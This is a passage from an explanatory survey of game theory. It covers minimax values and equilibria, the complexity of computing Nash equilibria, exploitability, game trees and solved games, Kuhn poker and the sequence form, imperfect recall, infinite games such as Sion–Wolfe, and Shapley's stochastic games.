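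The row player's equilibrium mix makes the column player indifferent between Left and Right, so it depends on the column player's payoffs. The row player's minimax mix gives the row player the same payoff against both columns, so it depends only on the row player's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, each player's payoffs are the negative of the other's, so both calculations give the same mix.

Sorin also describes differences in the mathematics. Proofs that a value exists can rely on separating convex sets, and they need the payoff to behave well only in each player's strategy separately. General existence proofs for equilibria rely on fixed-point theorems and need the payoffs to be continuous in all the strategies jointly. A large literature has since developed on selecting among equilibria, which is pointless for the value because there is only one. The recursive formulas for the values of repeated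 zero-sum games have no counterpart for equilibria of general-sum games.

This is a good case against treating the value as merely a special kind of equilibrium payoff, but the two ideas are still related. The existence of equilibria implies the minimax theorem. Sorin also points out that Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler used an auxiliary zero-sum game to prove that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which players may act on linked signals.

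### Finding an equilibrium of a general-sum game

In general-sum games, players' payoffs can depend heavily on which equilibrium they play. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) uses the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters get 8 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. Finding an equilibrium that gives a player at least a specified payoff is NP-complete in general, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time method.

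Finding even one equilibrium seems to be hard. Goldberg notes that linear programming would supply the probabilities if one knew which pure strategies each of two players uses, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The usual way to show that such a problem is hard is to prove it NP-complete, but this is very unlikely to work here because an equilibrium always exists. Nimrod Megiddo showed that if the problem were NP-complete, every logical formula with no solution would have a short proof of that fact, which complexity theorists doubt almost as much as P equals NP.

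Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a class for problems of this kind, PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed version". He based it on a problem called End of the Line, which uses a huge network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A small circuit computes the neighbours of any point. The solver starts at a point with an arrow out but none in, and must find another point where a line begins or ends. Such a point must exist, because the network is finite and the line can't run back into itself. But if each point has an n-digit binary label, there are 2ⁿ points, and following the line to its end could take exponentially long.

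A problem belongs to PPAD if one can convert it into End of the Line in polynomial time. It is PPAD-complete if one can also convert End of the Line into it, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had already proved the same for four-player games.

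PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, as Goldberg concedes. If P equals NP, every PPAD problem is easy, so a proof that PPAD problems are hard would also prove that P does not equal NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps only to a limited extent. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players at an ε of about 0.31, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that no polynomial-time algorithm exists below some fixed ε, assuming that End of the Line takes close to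 exponential time. Preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude in 2026 reported refutations of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, through faster algorithms for an NP-complete problem. Deng and colleagues note that these reported results don't directly contradict Rubinstein's assumption, which already allows for savings of that size.

Roughgarden is warier of concluding that players will find equilibria in zero-sum games, where computation is easy, than of concluding that they will miss them elsewhere. His reason is that people in a game don't behave like a linear programming solver. A plausible way for players to reach equilibrium by playing repeatedly would be better evidence that they find it.

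### Exploitability and the duality gap

Algorithms for large games usually stop at strategies that are only close to equilibrium, so it helps to measure how close they are. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a row player's strategy as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. For a column player's strategy, it is the most the column player could lose by using it, minus the value. The duality gap of a pair of strategies is the sum of their exploitabilities.

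Suppose both players in the running game, whose value is 2/5, choose each of their pure strategies with probability 1/2:

| Player mixing evenly | Opponent's best response | Row player's payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player | Left | −1/2 | 0.9 |
| Column player | Top | 1/2 | 0.1 |

The duality gap is 1, which is also the second payoff minus the first, because the value cancels out. Two best-response calculations are therefore enough to find the gap even in a game that nobody has solved. The two payoffs also bound the unknown value, here between −1/2 and 1/2. In a game that treats both players alike, the value is 0, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for the video games in its experiments, so each player's exploitability can be calculated separately too.

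A player's exploitability can differ from what the opponent would gain by switching now. When both players mix evenly, the row player averages 1/4. The column player could gain 3/4 by switching to Left, and the row player could gain 1/4 by switching to Top. These gains also add up to 1, but they differ from the exploitabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 because the current payoff is below the value. Since the larger gain is 3/4, the pair is a 3/4-equilibrium. In general, according to *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025), a pair with a gap below ε is an ε-equilibrium, and an ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε.

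Papers define these terms differently. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the sum of both players' losses, so a reported figure may be one player's loss or both players' combined. Sorin uses "duality gap" only for the difference between the min-max and max-min values, which is zero in every finite game with mixed strategies.

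The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) uses the fact that the gap is convex in the two strategies. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a method that keeps reducing the gap can't get stuck at a local minimum away from equilibrium. The corresponding sum of gains in the road game is not convex. It is zero when both drivers keep left and when both keep right, but if both keep left with probability 3/4, each could gain 1.375 by always keeping left.

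## Games played over several moves with hidden information

The payoff matrix of a game grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A player who may face 20 decisions, each with two options, has more than a million plans, so games with many moves are easier to handle in extensive form, as a tree of moves.

### The game tree

The tree starts at a single node, the root. Each node belongs to one of the players or to chance, and the branches leaving it are the possible moves. At a chance node, such as the deal of the cards, fixed probabilities determine the branch. Play follows one path from the root to an end point, which specifies the payoffs. A node represents the full history of play up to that point, so two orders of moves that produce the same board position lead to different nodes.

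Players don't always know which node the game has reached. An information set is a set of nodes that the player to move can't tell apart. The player must choose the same move, or give the moves the same probabilities, at every node in the set. A game has perfect information if every information set contains only one node, as in chess. It has perfect recall if the players never forget what they knew or did earlier. Poker has perfect recall but not perfect information.

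In the tree for the running example, the row player chooses Top or Bottom at the root, and the column player then chooses Left or Right. If the column player sees the first choice, the row player should choose Top, which gives the row player 0 after the column player's best reply, whereas Bottom gives −2. If the column player doesn't see the first choice, the column player's two nodes form one information set, and the tree describes the same game as the matrix, with a value of 2/5.

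### Backward induction and games like chess

When the column player can see the first choice, backward induction solves the tree. It works out the last decisions first, replaces each with its result, and continues towards the root. At a chance node, the result is the average over the branches, weighted by their probabilities.

For a slightly longer example, suppose there are five matches on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one or two matches left, the player to move can take them all and win. With three left, either move leaves one or two, so the other player can win. With four or five left, the player to move can leave three and win. The player who starts can therefore win by first taking two matches.

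The same argument works for any finite two-player game of perfect information that ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Either one player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw, and neither needs to randomise. Hamkins (2025), in *The fundamental theorem of finite games*, points out that "chess is a draw" could mean only that neither side can force a win, or it could mean that each side has a method of play that never loses. The theorem shows that these are equivalent.

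Textbooks usually credit this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. According to *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997), he did not use backward induction, as many textbooks say he did, and he allowed games to go on for ever. He mainly asked how quickly a player in a winning position can win. He answered that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a player who reached the same position twice could have played the later move the first time. Dénes König objected that the opponent might then reply differently. László Kalmár completed the argument soon afterwards by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without any position occurring twice. Kalmár also stated clearly what people now call Zermelo's theorem.

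Kalmár's result is relevant to real chess, where repeating a position can lead to a draw. The repetition rule can't take away a forced win, because the winning side never needs to repeat a position. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, likewise concludes that repetition doesn't change the value of chess.

### Which board games have been solved

Backward induction shows that chess has a value, but we don't know what it is because the game tree is far too large to search completely. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three degrees of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the value of the starting position but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also have a practical strategy that achieves the value from the start, and strongly solved if we know the value of every position that can arise.

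A program can solve a game by retrograde analysis, working backwards from the final positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists nine men's morris, awari and checkers among the solved games. The checkers program Chinook was strong largely because it had a database of endings with eight pieces. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that it is a draw.

Othello is also a draw. It has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa weakly solved it with alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play once it can no longer affect the result. Takizawa first predicted the results of positions with 36 empty squares and worked out which of them a proof would need. A supercomputer then solved those positions exactly. Whenever a result differed from the prediction, the program recalculated which further positions the proof needed.

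Connect Four is smaller, and programs could already find the best move by searching. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) produced a strong solution as a look-up table, which people had thought infeasible.

Nobody knows the value of chess. Programs play it far better than any human, but they choose moves without proving that those moves are the best available. In September 2026 Elon Musk predicted that "chess will be fully solved one day", since so few moves are worth considering. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, agrees that only a few moves in each position are serious, but notes that solving a game means establishing its result mathematically. A proof must also cover the opponent's bad moves.

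Go on the standard 19-by-19 board is even further from a solution. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved a number of boards with up to 30 intersections. Black wins by all 25 points on the 5-by-5 board but by only 4 on the 5-by-6 board. For boards with at least two rows, the work needed to solve them grows roughly tenfold for every two or three intersections added. They estimate that the 6-by-6 board would take at least 10¹⁴ search steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines. If the work kept growing at that rate, the 19-by-19 board would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as much as the 5-by-6 board.

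In Go, unlike chess, the repetition rule can change the value. Earlier researchers used a rule that forbids only the immediate recapture of a single stone and lifts the ban after a pass. With that rule, Black captures the whole 4-by-7 board and wins by 28 points. Kharma and Schintke used positional superko, which forbids recreating any earlier board position, and found that Black wins by only 12. In the line of play previously thought best, White can make a capture that Black isn't allowed to reverse. Superko also makes games harder to solve because the legal moves depend on the whole history. A program therefore can't automatically reuse its result when it reaches the same board by another route.

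### Why hidden cards break backward induction

Backward induction fails in even the smallest poker games. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, has only three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players, the opener and the responder, each pay an ante of 1 and get one card, and the third card stays hidden. The opener checks or bets 1. If the opener bets, the responder folds or calls. If the opener checks, the responder checks or bets 1, and if the responder bets, the opener folds or calls. A player who folds loses the ante. Otherwise the player with the higher card wins 1 if nobody bet and 2 if a bet was called.

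Suppose the responder has the queen and the opener bets. The opener has either the jack or the king, and the responder can't tell which. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so calling is better if the opener has the jack more than a quarter of the time. Both cards were equally likely in the deal, but the opener may not bet equally often with each. The responder should fold if the opener bets only with the king, and call if the opener always bets with either card.

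The responder's best final decision therefore depends on how the opener plays earlier in the game, and the opener's best play depends on how often the responder calls. Even the value of betting with the king depends on how often the opener makes the same bet with the jack, because a responder who never sees a bluff will stop calling with the queen. In chess, by contrast, a player can work out the result of an endgame without knowing how likely each earlier move was.

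### Behaviour strategies and the sequence form

One could solve Kuhn poker as a matrix. For each of the three cards, the opener decides whether to bet and whether to call a bet after checking, and the responder decides whether to bet after a check and whether to call a bet. That makes six two-way decisions for each player, so each has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, and the matrix has 4,096 entries.

A behaviour strategy is more compact than a mixed strategy. The player randomises separately at each information set instead of choosing a complete plan at random before the game. In Kuhn poker, a behaviour strategy takes six probabilities. Kuhn proved in 1953 that players with perfect recall can do as well with behaviour strategies as with mixed ones, because for every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that leads to each end point with the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

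For example, suppose an opener with the queen chooses with equal probability among three plans: bet, check and fold to a bet, or check and call a bet. The equivalent behaviour strategy is to check with probability 2/3 and, if the opponent then bets, to call with probability 1/2. This 1/2 is the conditional probability of calling given a check, which an opener who remembers having checked can use.

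But behaviour strategies don't fit into a linear program, because the probability of checking and then calling is the product of two unknowns. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, notes that the expected payoff isn't even convex in the separate probabilities.

The sequence form solves this by treating the products as the unknowns. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* assigns an unknown to each sequence of a player's own moves. In Kuhn poker the opener has 13 sequences: the empty one and, for each card, "bet", "check", "check, fold" and "check, call". The responder also has 13: the empty one and, for each card, a check or a bet after a check, and a fold or a call after a bet.

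The unknown for a sequence is the probability that the player makes all the moves in it, assuming that the deal and the opponent's moves allow them. The empty sequence has probability 1, and no probability is negative. When the opener has the queen, the other constraints are:

| Decision | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Bet or check | x(bet) + x(check) = 1 |
| Fold or call after checking | x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check) |

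The constraints for the jack and the king have the same form, so the opener has 13 unknowns and seven equations. Dividing x(check, call) by x(check) gives the probability of calling after a check. If x(check) is zero, the opener never faces that decision and can choose anything.

The opener's expected payoff is a sum over end points, where each term is the payoff times the probability of the deal times one unknown for each player. With the responder's strategy fixed, this sum is linear in the opener's unknowns, and finding the best response is a linear program. Its dual has one unknown for each of the opener's information sets and one for the start of the game. At the optimum, the unknown for an information set is the most the opener can earn from there on, weighted by the probability that the deal and the responder's moves lead there, which is the value that backward induction against a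 known opponent computes.

The responder wants to make the opener's best-response payoff as low as possible. Because the responder's unknowns also enter the dual linearly, they can become variables in the same program:

minimise e·u subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay, Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

Here y is the list of the responder's sequence probabilities, and u is the list of the dual's unknowns. A contains the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the deals. Ex = e stands for the opener's seven equations, and Fy = f stands for the responder's. For Kuhn poker, this program has 20 unknowns, while the matrix-based program has 65.

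The linear program grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. I. V. Romanovskii had the idea in the early 1960s, and Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and von Stengel developed it in the 1990s. Researchers have used it to solve simplified versions of Texas hold'em with about ten million positions. For much larger trees, they use iterative methods such as counterfactual regret minimisation.

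### The solution of Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand, because some of the decisions are obvious. A player facing a bet should always call with the king and fold with the jack. If the first player checks, the second should always bet with the king. Neither player gains by betting with the queen, since an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call.

The remaining probabilities have to make the opponent indifferent. A player who calls risks 1 to win 3 (the two antes and the bet), so calling with the queen breaks even when a quarter of the opponent's bets are bluffs with the jack. Since the responder always bets with the king after a check, they should bluff with the jack a third of the time. Likewise, an opener who bets with the jack with probability α should bet with the king with probability 3α.

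A player who bluffs risks 1 to win the two antes, so the bluff breaks even if the opponent folds a third of the time. When the opener bluffs with the jack, the responder is equally likely to have the queen or the king. A player with the king never folds, so the responder must fold the queen two-thirds of the time and call otherwise. When the responder bluffs, the opener has either the queen, with which they always check, or the king, with which they check with probability 1 − 3α. To fold to a third of these bluffs, the opener must call with the queen with probability α + 1/3.

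| Card | Opener bets | Opener calls after checking | Responder bets after a check | Responder calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | α | never | 1/3 | never |
| Queen | never | α + 1/3 | never | 1/3 |
| King | 3α | always | always | always |

The opener can choose any α from 0 to 1/3, while the responder has only one minimax strategy. With α = 0 the opener always checks first, and with α = 1/3 the opener always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. In the sequence form, the opener's minimax strategies lie on the line segment between these two extremes.

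The value follows from the most the opener can earn with each card against the responder's strategy. With the jack, the opener loses 1 on average, whether by checking and folding or by bluffing. With the queen, the opener can check and fold to any bet. This earns an average of 1/3 when the responder has the jack, because the responder then checks two-thirds of the time, and −1 when the responder has the king, for an average of −1/3. With the king, checking wins 1 when the responder has the queen and an average of 4/3 when the responder has the jack, for an average of 7/6. The average of −1, −1/3 and 7/6 is −1/18, so the responder can hold the opener to that.

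The opener can also guarantee −1/18, for example by using α = 0. If the responder never bluffs, the six equally likely deals turn out as follows:

| Opener | Responder | Play | Opener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | Responder bets, opener folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Both check | 1 |
| Queen | King | Responder bets, opener calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
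| King | Jack | Both check | 1 |
| King | Queen | Both check | 1 |

The payoffs add up to −1/3, which is −1/18 per hand. The responder can't improve on this by bluffing with the jack, because the average gain of 1 against the queen is cancelled by the loss of 1 against the king. Betting with the queen or checking with the king would only help the opener. The value is therefore −1/18. The deal favours neither player, so the opener loses on average because they have to act first.

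The opener can play optimally without ever bluffing, but the responder can't. If the responder never bluffed and otherwise kept to the minimax strategy, the opener could fold the queen whenever the responder bet, and use α = 1/3 for the other cards. The opener would then average 0 with the queen instead of −1/3, and would win an average of 1/18 per hand overall instead of losing 1/18.

### Players who forget

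The sequence form requires perfect recall. Players who forget are also worth studying, because a team whose members can't share what they know acts like a single forgetful player. The card game bridge, in which partners can't see each other's hands, is the main motivation for *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020).

Suppose two partners each secretly call heads or tails while an opponent guesses heads or tails. The opponent pays the team 1 if both partners make the call the opponent didn't guess, and nothing otherwise. If the partners can toss a coin together beforehand and both call the result, they guarantee an average of 1/2. If they must randomise separately, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which guarantees an average of only 1/4. The shared coin toss is a mixed strategy with no equivalent behaviour strategy, so the conclusion of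 Kuhn's theorem does not hold in this game.

The minimax theorem also fails if the team can use only behaviour strategies. The team can guarantee at most 1/4, but the opponent can't hold it below 1/2, because the team can do at least that well by always making the call that the opponent guesses less often.

The sequence form fails at the second partner's call. As von Stengel explains, it requires the same sequence of the player's own moves to lead to every node in an information set, but this call can follow either heads or tails. The second partner must call heads with the same probability in both cases, so x(heads, heads)/x(heads) must equal x(tails, heads)/x(tails). Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, so this equation can't be a constraint in a linear program.

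Daphne Koller and Megiddo (1992) also found that a player with imperfect recall may need irrational probabilities. This happens in the partners' game if the team gets 2 instead of 1 when it wins with two calls of tails. Partners who randomise separately should then each call heads with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.586, which guarantees the team an expected payoff of 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343.

Koller and Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff, and that the problem is harder still if both players have imperfect recall. Turning a logical formula into a game shows why the problem is hard. The formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The opponent picks a clause, and the player must say whether each of its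 three variables is true or false, one at a time. The player never learns which clause was picked and forgets each answer before the next question. The player wins if the answers make the clause true.

Because the player knows only the name of the current variable, a pure strategy assigns true or false to every variable in the formula. The player can therefore guarantee a win exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The tree has only eight end points for each clause, so a fast way to solve such games would also solve the logical problem quickly. A player who could see and remember the clause would always win, since a single clause is easy to make true.

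## Infinite games, and games without a value

Von Neumann's theorem assumes that each player has finitely many pure strategies. In many games players have infinitely many, because they can choose any point in a range, such as a price or an angle, or because the game can go on for ever. Such a game may have no value, even if the players can randomise.

Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the one with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Whatever probabilities the row player uses, the column player can name a number so large that the row player almost never beats it. The row player therefore can't guarantee anything better than −1. By the same argument, the column player can't hold the row player below +1.

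### Conditions that restore the theorem

The number-naming game has no value because the numbers are unbounded. Minimax theorems for infinite games usually require compact strategy sets. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points, like the range from 0 to 1 with both ends included.

Maurice Sion proved the best-known general theorem in 1958. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, state a simple version. If both players choose from compact convex sets, and the payoff is continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's, then the game has a value and both players can play optimally without randomising. The finite theorem is a special case, because the mixed strategies of a matrix game form a compact convex set and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities.

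Sion's full theorem has weaker conditions. Only one of the two sets has to be compact. The payoff need only be quasi-concave in the maximiser's choice, which means that a point between two choices is never worse for the maximiser than both of them. The same condition applies to the minimiser with the roles reversed. The payoff may also jump, provided that it is upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's choice and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's. An upper semicontinuous function can jump up on reaching a point but not down, and the reverse holds for a lower semicontinuous function.

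If the payoff has the wrong curvature, the players may need to randomise. Suppose the row player picks x and the column player picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the row player earns (x − y)². If the row player must announce x first, the column player copies it and the row player earns nothing. If the column player must announce y first, the best choice is 1/2, which limits the row player to 1/4. The row player can close this gap by tossing a fair coin to choose either 0 or 1, which earns an average of at least 1/4 against every y.

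Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has a value in mixed strategies if both strategy sets are compact and the payoff is upper or lower semicontinuous in the two choices together. The payoff's curvature doesn't matter, because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to compute the value. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker counted finding a general method for infinite games among the open problems of the 1950s, and Dimou describes the problem as still only partly solved. Pablo Parrilo showed that semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming to matrices, solves games whose payoff is a polynomial in the two players' choices.

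### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game that has no value even though both players choose from a compact interval. The row player picks x and the column player picks y, both from 0 to 1. The row player loses 1 if y exceeds x by less than 1/2, gets 0 if y equals x or exceeds it by exactly 1/2, and wins 1 otherwise.

The row player can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability:

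| Column player's y | x = 0 | x = 1/2 | x = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

No other mixed strategy guarantees more. Let m be the probability that the row player picks a number below 1/2. If m is at most 1/3, the column player can pick y = 1. Only numbers below 1/2 win against that, so the row player averages at most 1/3. If m is more than 1/3, the column player can pick y just below 1/2. The row player then loses with almost all the numbers below 1/2 and wins with the rest, so the average is close to 1 − 2m, which is less than 1/3.

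The column player can hold the row player to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7:

| Row player's x | y = 1/4 | y = 1/2 | y = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Between 0 and 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 1/4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2/7 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |

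The column player can't guarantee a loss smaller than 3/7. Let a be the probability of y = 1 and b the probability of a y below 1/2. If a is at most 4/7, the row player can choose x = 1 and earn 1 − a, which is at least 3/7. If a is more than 4/7 and b is at most 1/7, x = 0 earns at least a − b, which is more than 3/7. If a is more than 4/7 and b is more than 1/7, an x just below 1/2 earns close to 2(a + b) − 1, which is also more than 3/7. So the two guarantees are 1/3 and 3/7, and minimax reasoning doesn't determine a payoff between them.

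The game does not meet Glicksberg's semicontinuity condition. The payoff is 0 along the lines y = x and y = x + 1/2, but 1 on one side of each line and −1 on the other, so it is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous there. Changing the payoff on both lines to 1 makes it upper semicontinuous and gives the game a value of 1, because the row player always wins with x = 1. Changing it to −1 makes it lower semicontinuous and gives the game a value of 0. Each player can then guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0 by mixing two choices with equal probability, 0 and 1 for the row player and 1/2 and 1 for the column player.

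In the original game, each player wants to choose a number just below 1/2, but closer to 1/2 than the opponent's likely choices. If only the row player is limited to a finite list of numbers that includes 0, 1/2 and 1, Sion's theorem applies and the value is 1/3. If only the column player is limited to a finite list that includes 1/4, 1/2 and 1, the value is 3/7.

### When neither side's problem is convex

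A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces images, and the other classifies images as real or generated. Each side chooses its network's weights, often millions of them, and the payoff is neither concave in one side's weights nor convex in the other's. If the weights are bounded and the payoff is continuous, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a value in mixed strategies. But a mixed strategy here is a probability distribution over networks, and training normally produces a single network for each side.

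A game may have no saddle point in pure strategies. Suppose each player sets a dial to any angle, and the row player earns the cosine of the angle between the two dials. The row player wants the dials to match, and the column player wants them to point in opposite directions. Whoever moves second can get the outcome they want, so the row player earns −1 by moving first and 1 by moving second. If both choose an angle uniformly at random, the row player earns 0 on average.

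Researchers have therefore looked for a weaker kind of solution, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a pair always exists if δ is small enough compared with ε. In 2021 Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. They also proved that an algorithm limited to querying the payoff and its slope at chosen points may need exponentially many queries. Finding an approximate local minimum of a single smooth function is much easier, since gradient descent needs only polynomially many steps to reach a point where no small move helps much.

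Their proof used constraints that tie the two players' choices together, which is unusual in a game. In 2025, Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness even when each player chooses freely from a separate range. Even when training reaches such a pair, the result is much weaker than a minimax strategy, because an opponent could still gain a lot by making a large change.

### Shapley's stochastic games

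A game can also have infinitely many strategies because it has no last move. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Such a game is always in one of finitely many states, each with its own payoff matrix. The players choose actions simultaneously, and their choices determine both the payoff for that round and the probabilities of the next state. In the discounted version, the game stops after each round with some fixed probability, so later rounds count for less.

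For an example with two states, suppose the players repeat the running game and stop after each round with probability 1/5. If they choose Bottom and Right, the row player gets 2 as usual, but the game moves to a second state in which nobody earns anything more. Let a be the expected total that the row player can secure from the first state. Unless the players choose Bottom and Right, the rest of the game is worth 4a/5, because it continues with probability 4/5. The players therefore face this matrix:

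| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 + 4a/5 | 4a/5 |
| Bottom | −2 + 4a/5 | 2 |

The value of this matrix must equal a, which gives a = 5/4. The entries are then 2 and 1 in the top row and −1 and 2 in the bottom row. The row player chooses Top with probability 3/4, down from 4/5 in the one-round game, and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/4, down from 2/5. The column player now chooses Right more often because the row player's win at Bottom and Right also ends the earnings.

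Shapley proved that there is always exactly one solution. One can approximate it by guessing the value of every state, filling in the matrices with those guesses, and using the values of the matrices as the next guesses. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d, the matrix entries they produce differ by at most 4d/5 here, and so do the values of the matrices. Each repetition therefore shrinks any error by at least a fifth. Starting from 0, the next three guesses for the first state are 0.40, 0.68 and 0.87, and later guesses approach 1.25. A step that shrinks distances like this is called a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it leaves exactly one set of values, the solution, unchanged.

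Both players have optimal stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. A player who uses the minimax strategy for each state's matrix guarantees that state's value, counting the value of the next state, and the probability that the game is still going approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

A stochastic game can have an irrational value even when its payoffs are whole numbers, which cannot happen in a one-round game. If the chance of stopping in the example were 1/2, the value would be 6 − 2√7, or about 0.71.

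Attia and Oliu-Barton found a formula that gives the value of one starting state without solving for the others. They consider plans that always choose the same action in the same state. Each pair of plans gives an expected total, written as a ratio N/D, and they build a matrix with entries N − zD. The value of that matrix is 0 exactly when z is the value of the game. In the example, D is 1/5 if play stays in the first state and 1 if it leaves at once, so the entries are 1 − z/5 and −z/5 in the top row and −2 − z/5 and 2 − z in the bottom row. This matrix has value 0 at z = 5/4. A program can find z by repeatedly halving an interval, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states.

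### Games with no discounting

For very patient players, the natural payoff is the average per round over a long game. One can approach it by multiplying the discounted total by the stopping probability and letting that probability shrink to 0. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the result always converges. In the example it converges to 0, because a column player who always chooses Right never loses more than 2 in total.

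Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman showed in the early 1980s that the limit is a value in a strong sense. For any margin ε, the row player has a strategy that secures at least the limit minus ε per round in every sufficiently long game, and the column player has one that concedes at most the limit plus ε. The players don't need to know how long the game will last.

These strategies may have to depend on past play, as they do in the Big Match. Every day the column player picks 0 or 1 and the row player tries to predict it, earning 1 if correct and 0 if not. This continues until the row player predicts 1, after which that day's payoff repeats forever. A column player who tosses a fair coin every day holds the row player's expected average payoff to 1/2.

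No stationary strategy guarantees the row player more than 0. If the row player predicts 1 with a fixed positive probability each day, and the column player always picks 0, the row player will eventually predict 1 wrongly and receive 0 forever. If the row player never predicts 1, the column player can always pick 1, making every prediction wrong.

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the game in 1968. In their strategy, the row player starts with a large number N, adds one for each 0 the column player has picked and subtracts one for each 1. If the total is s, the row player predicts 1 with probability 1/(s + 1)², so they are most likely to predict 1 after the column player has picked many 1s. The strategy guarantees an average of N/(2(N + 1)), which is as close to 1/2 as the row player wants if N is large enough.

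### Mean-payoff, parity and simple stochastic games

When only one player moves in each state and both players see everything, neither needs to randomise. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) studies one such game, the mean-payoff game, which is played on a network of points joined by arrows that each have a cost. Each point belongs to one player, who chooses which arrow to follow from it. One player wants to minimise the long-run average cost and the other wants to maximise it. Both have optimal positional strategies, which always follow the same arrow from the same point. When both use them, play ends up going round a cycle, and the value is that cycle's average cost.

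A simple stochastic game has no costs but adds points where a coin toss determines which arrow the play follows. One player tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target, and the other tries to minimise it. In a parity game, each point has a whole number. Under the rule in *Favorite Theorems* (2024), the first player, Alice, wins if the largest number visited infinitely often is even.

Parity games are useful for checking computer systems. For example, a server may be required to answer every request eventually, whatever its users do. A state has label 1 if a request is waiting and 2 if none is. The server meets the requirement exactly when the play keeps returning to states labelled 2, so that 2 is the largest label visited infinitely often. According to *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), the same method can express every requirement in linear-time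 temporal logic, a standard language for specifying how systems should behave over time.

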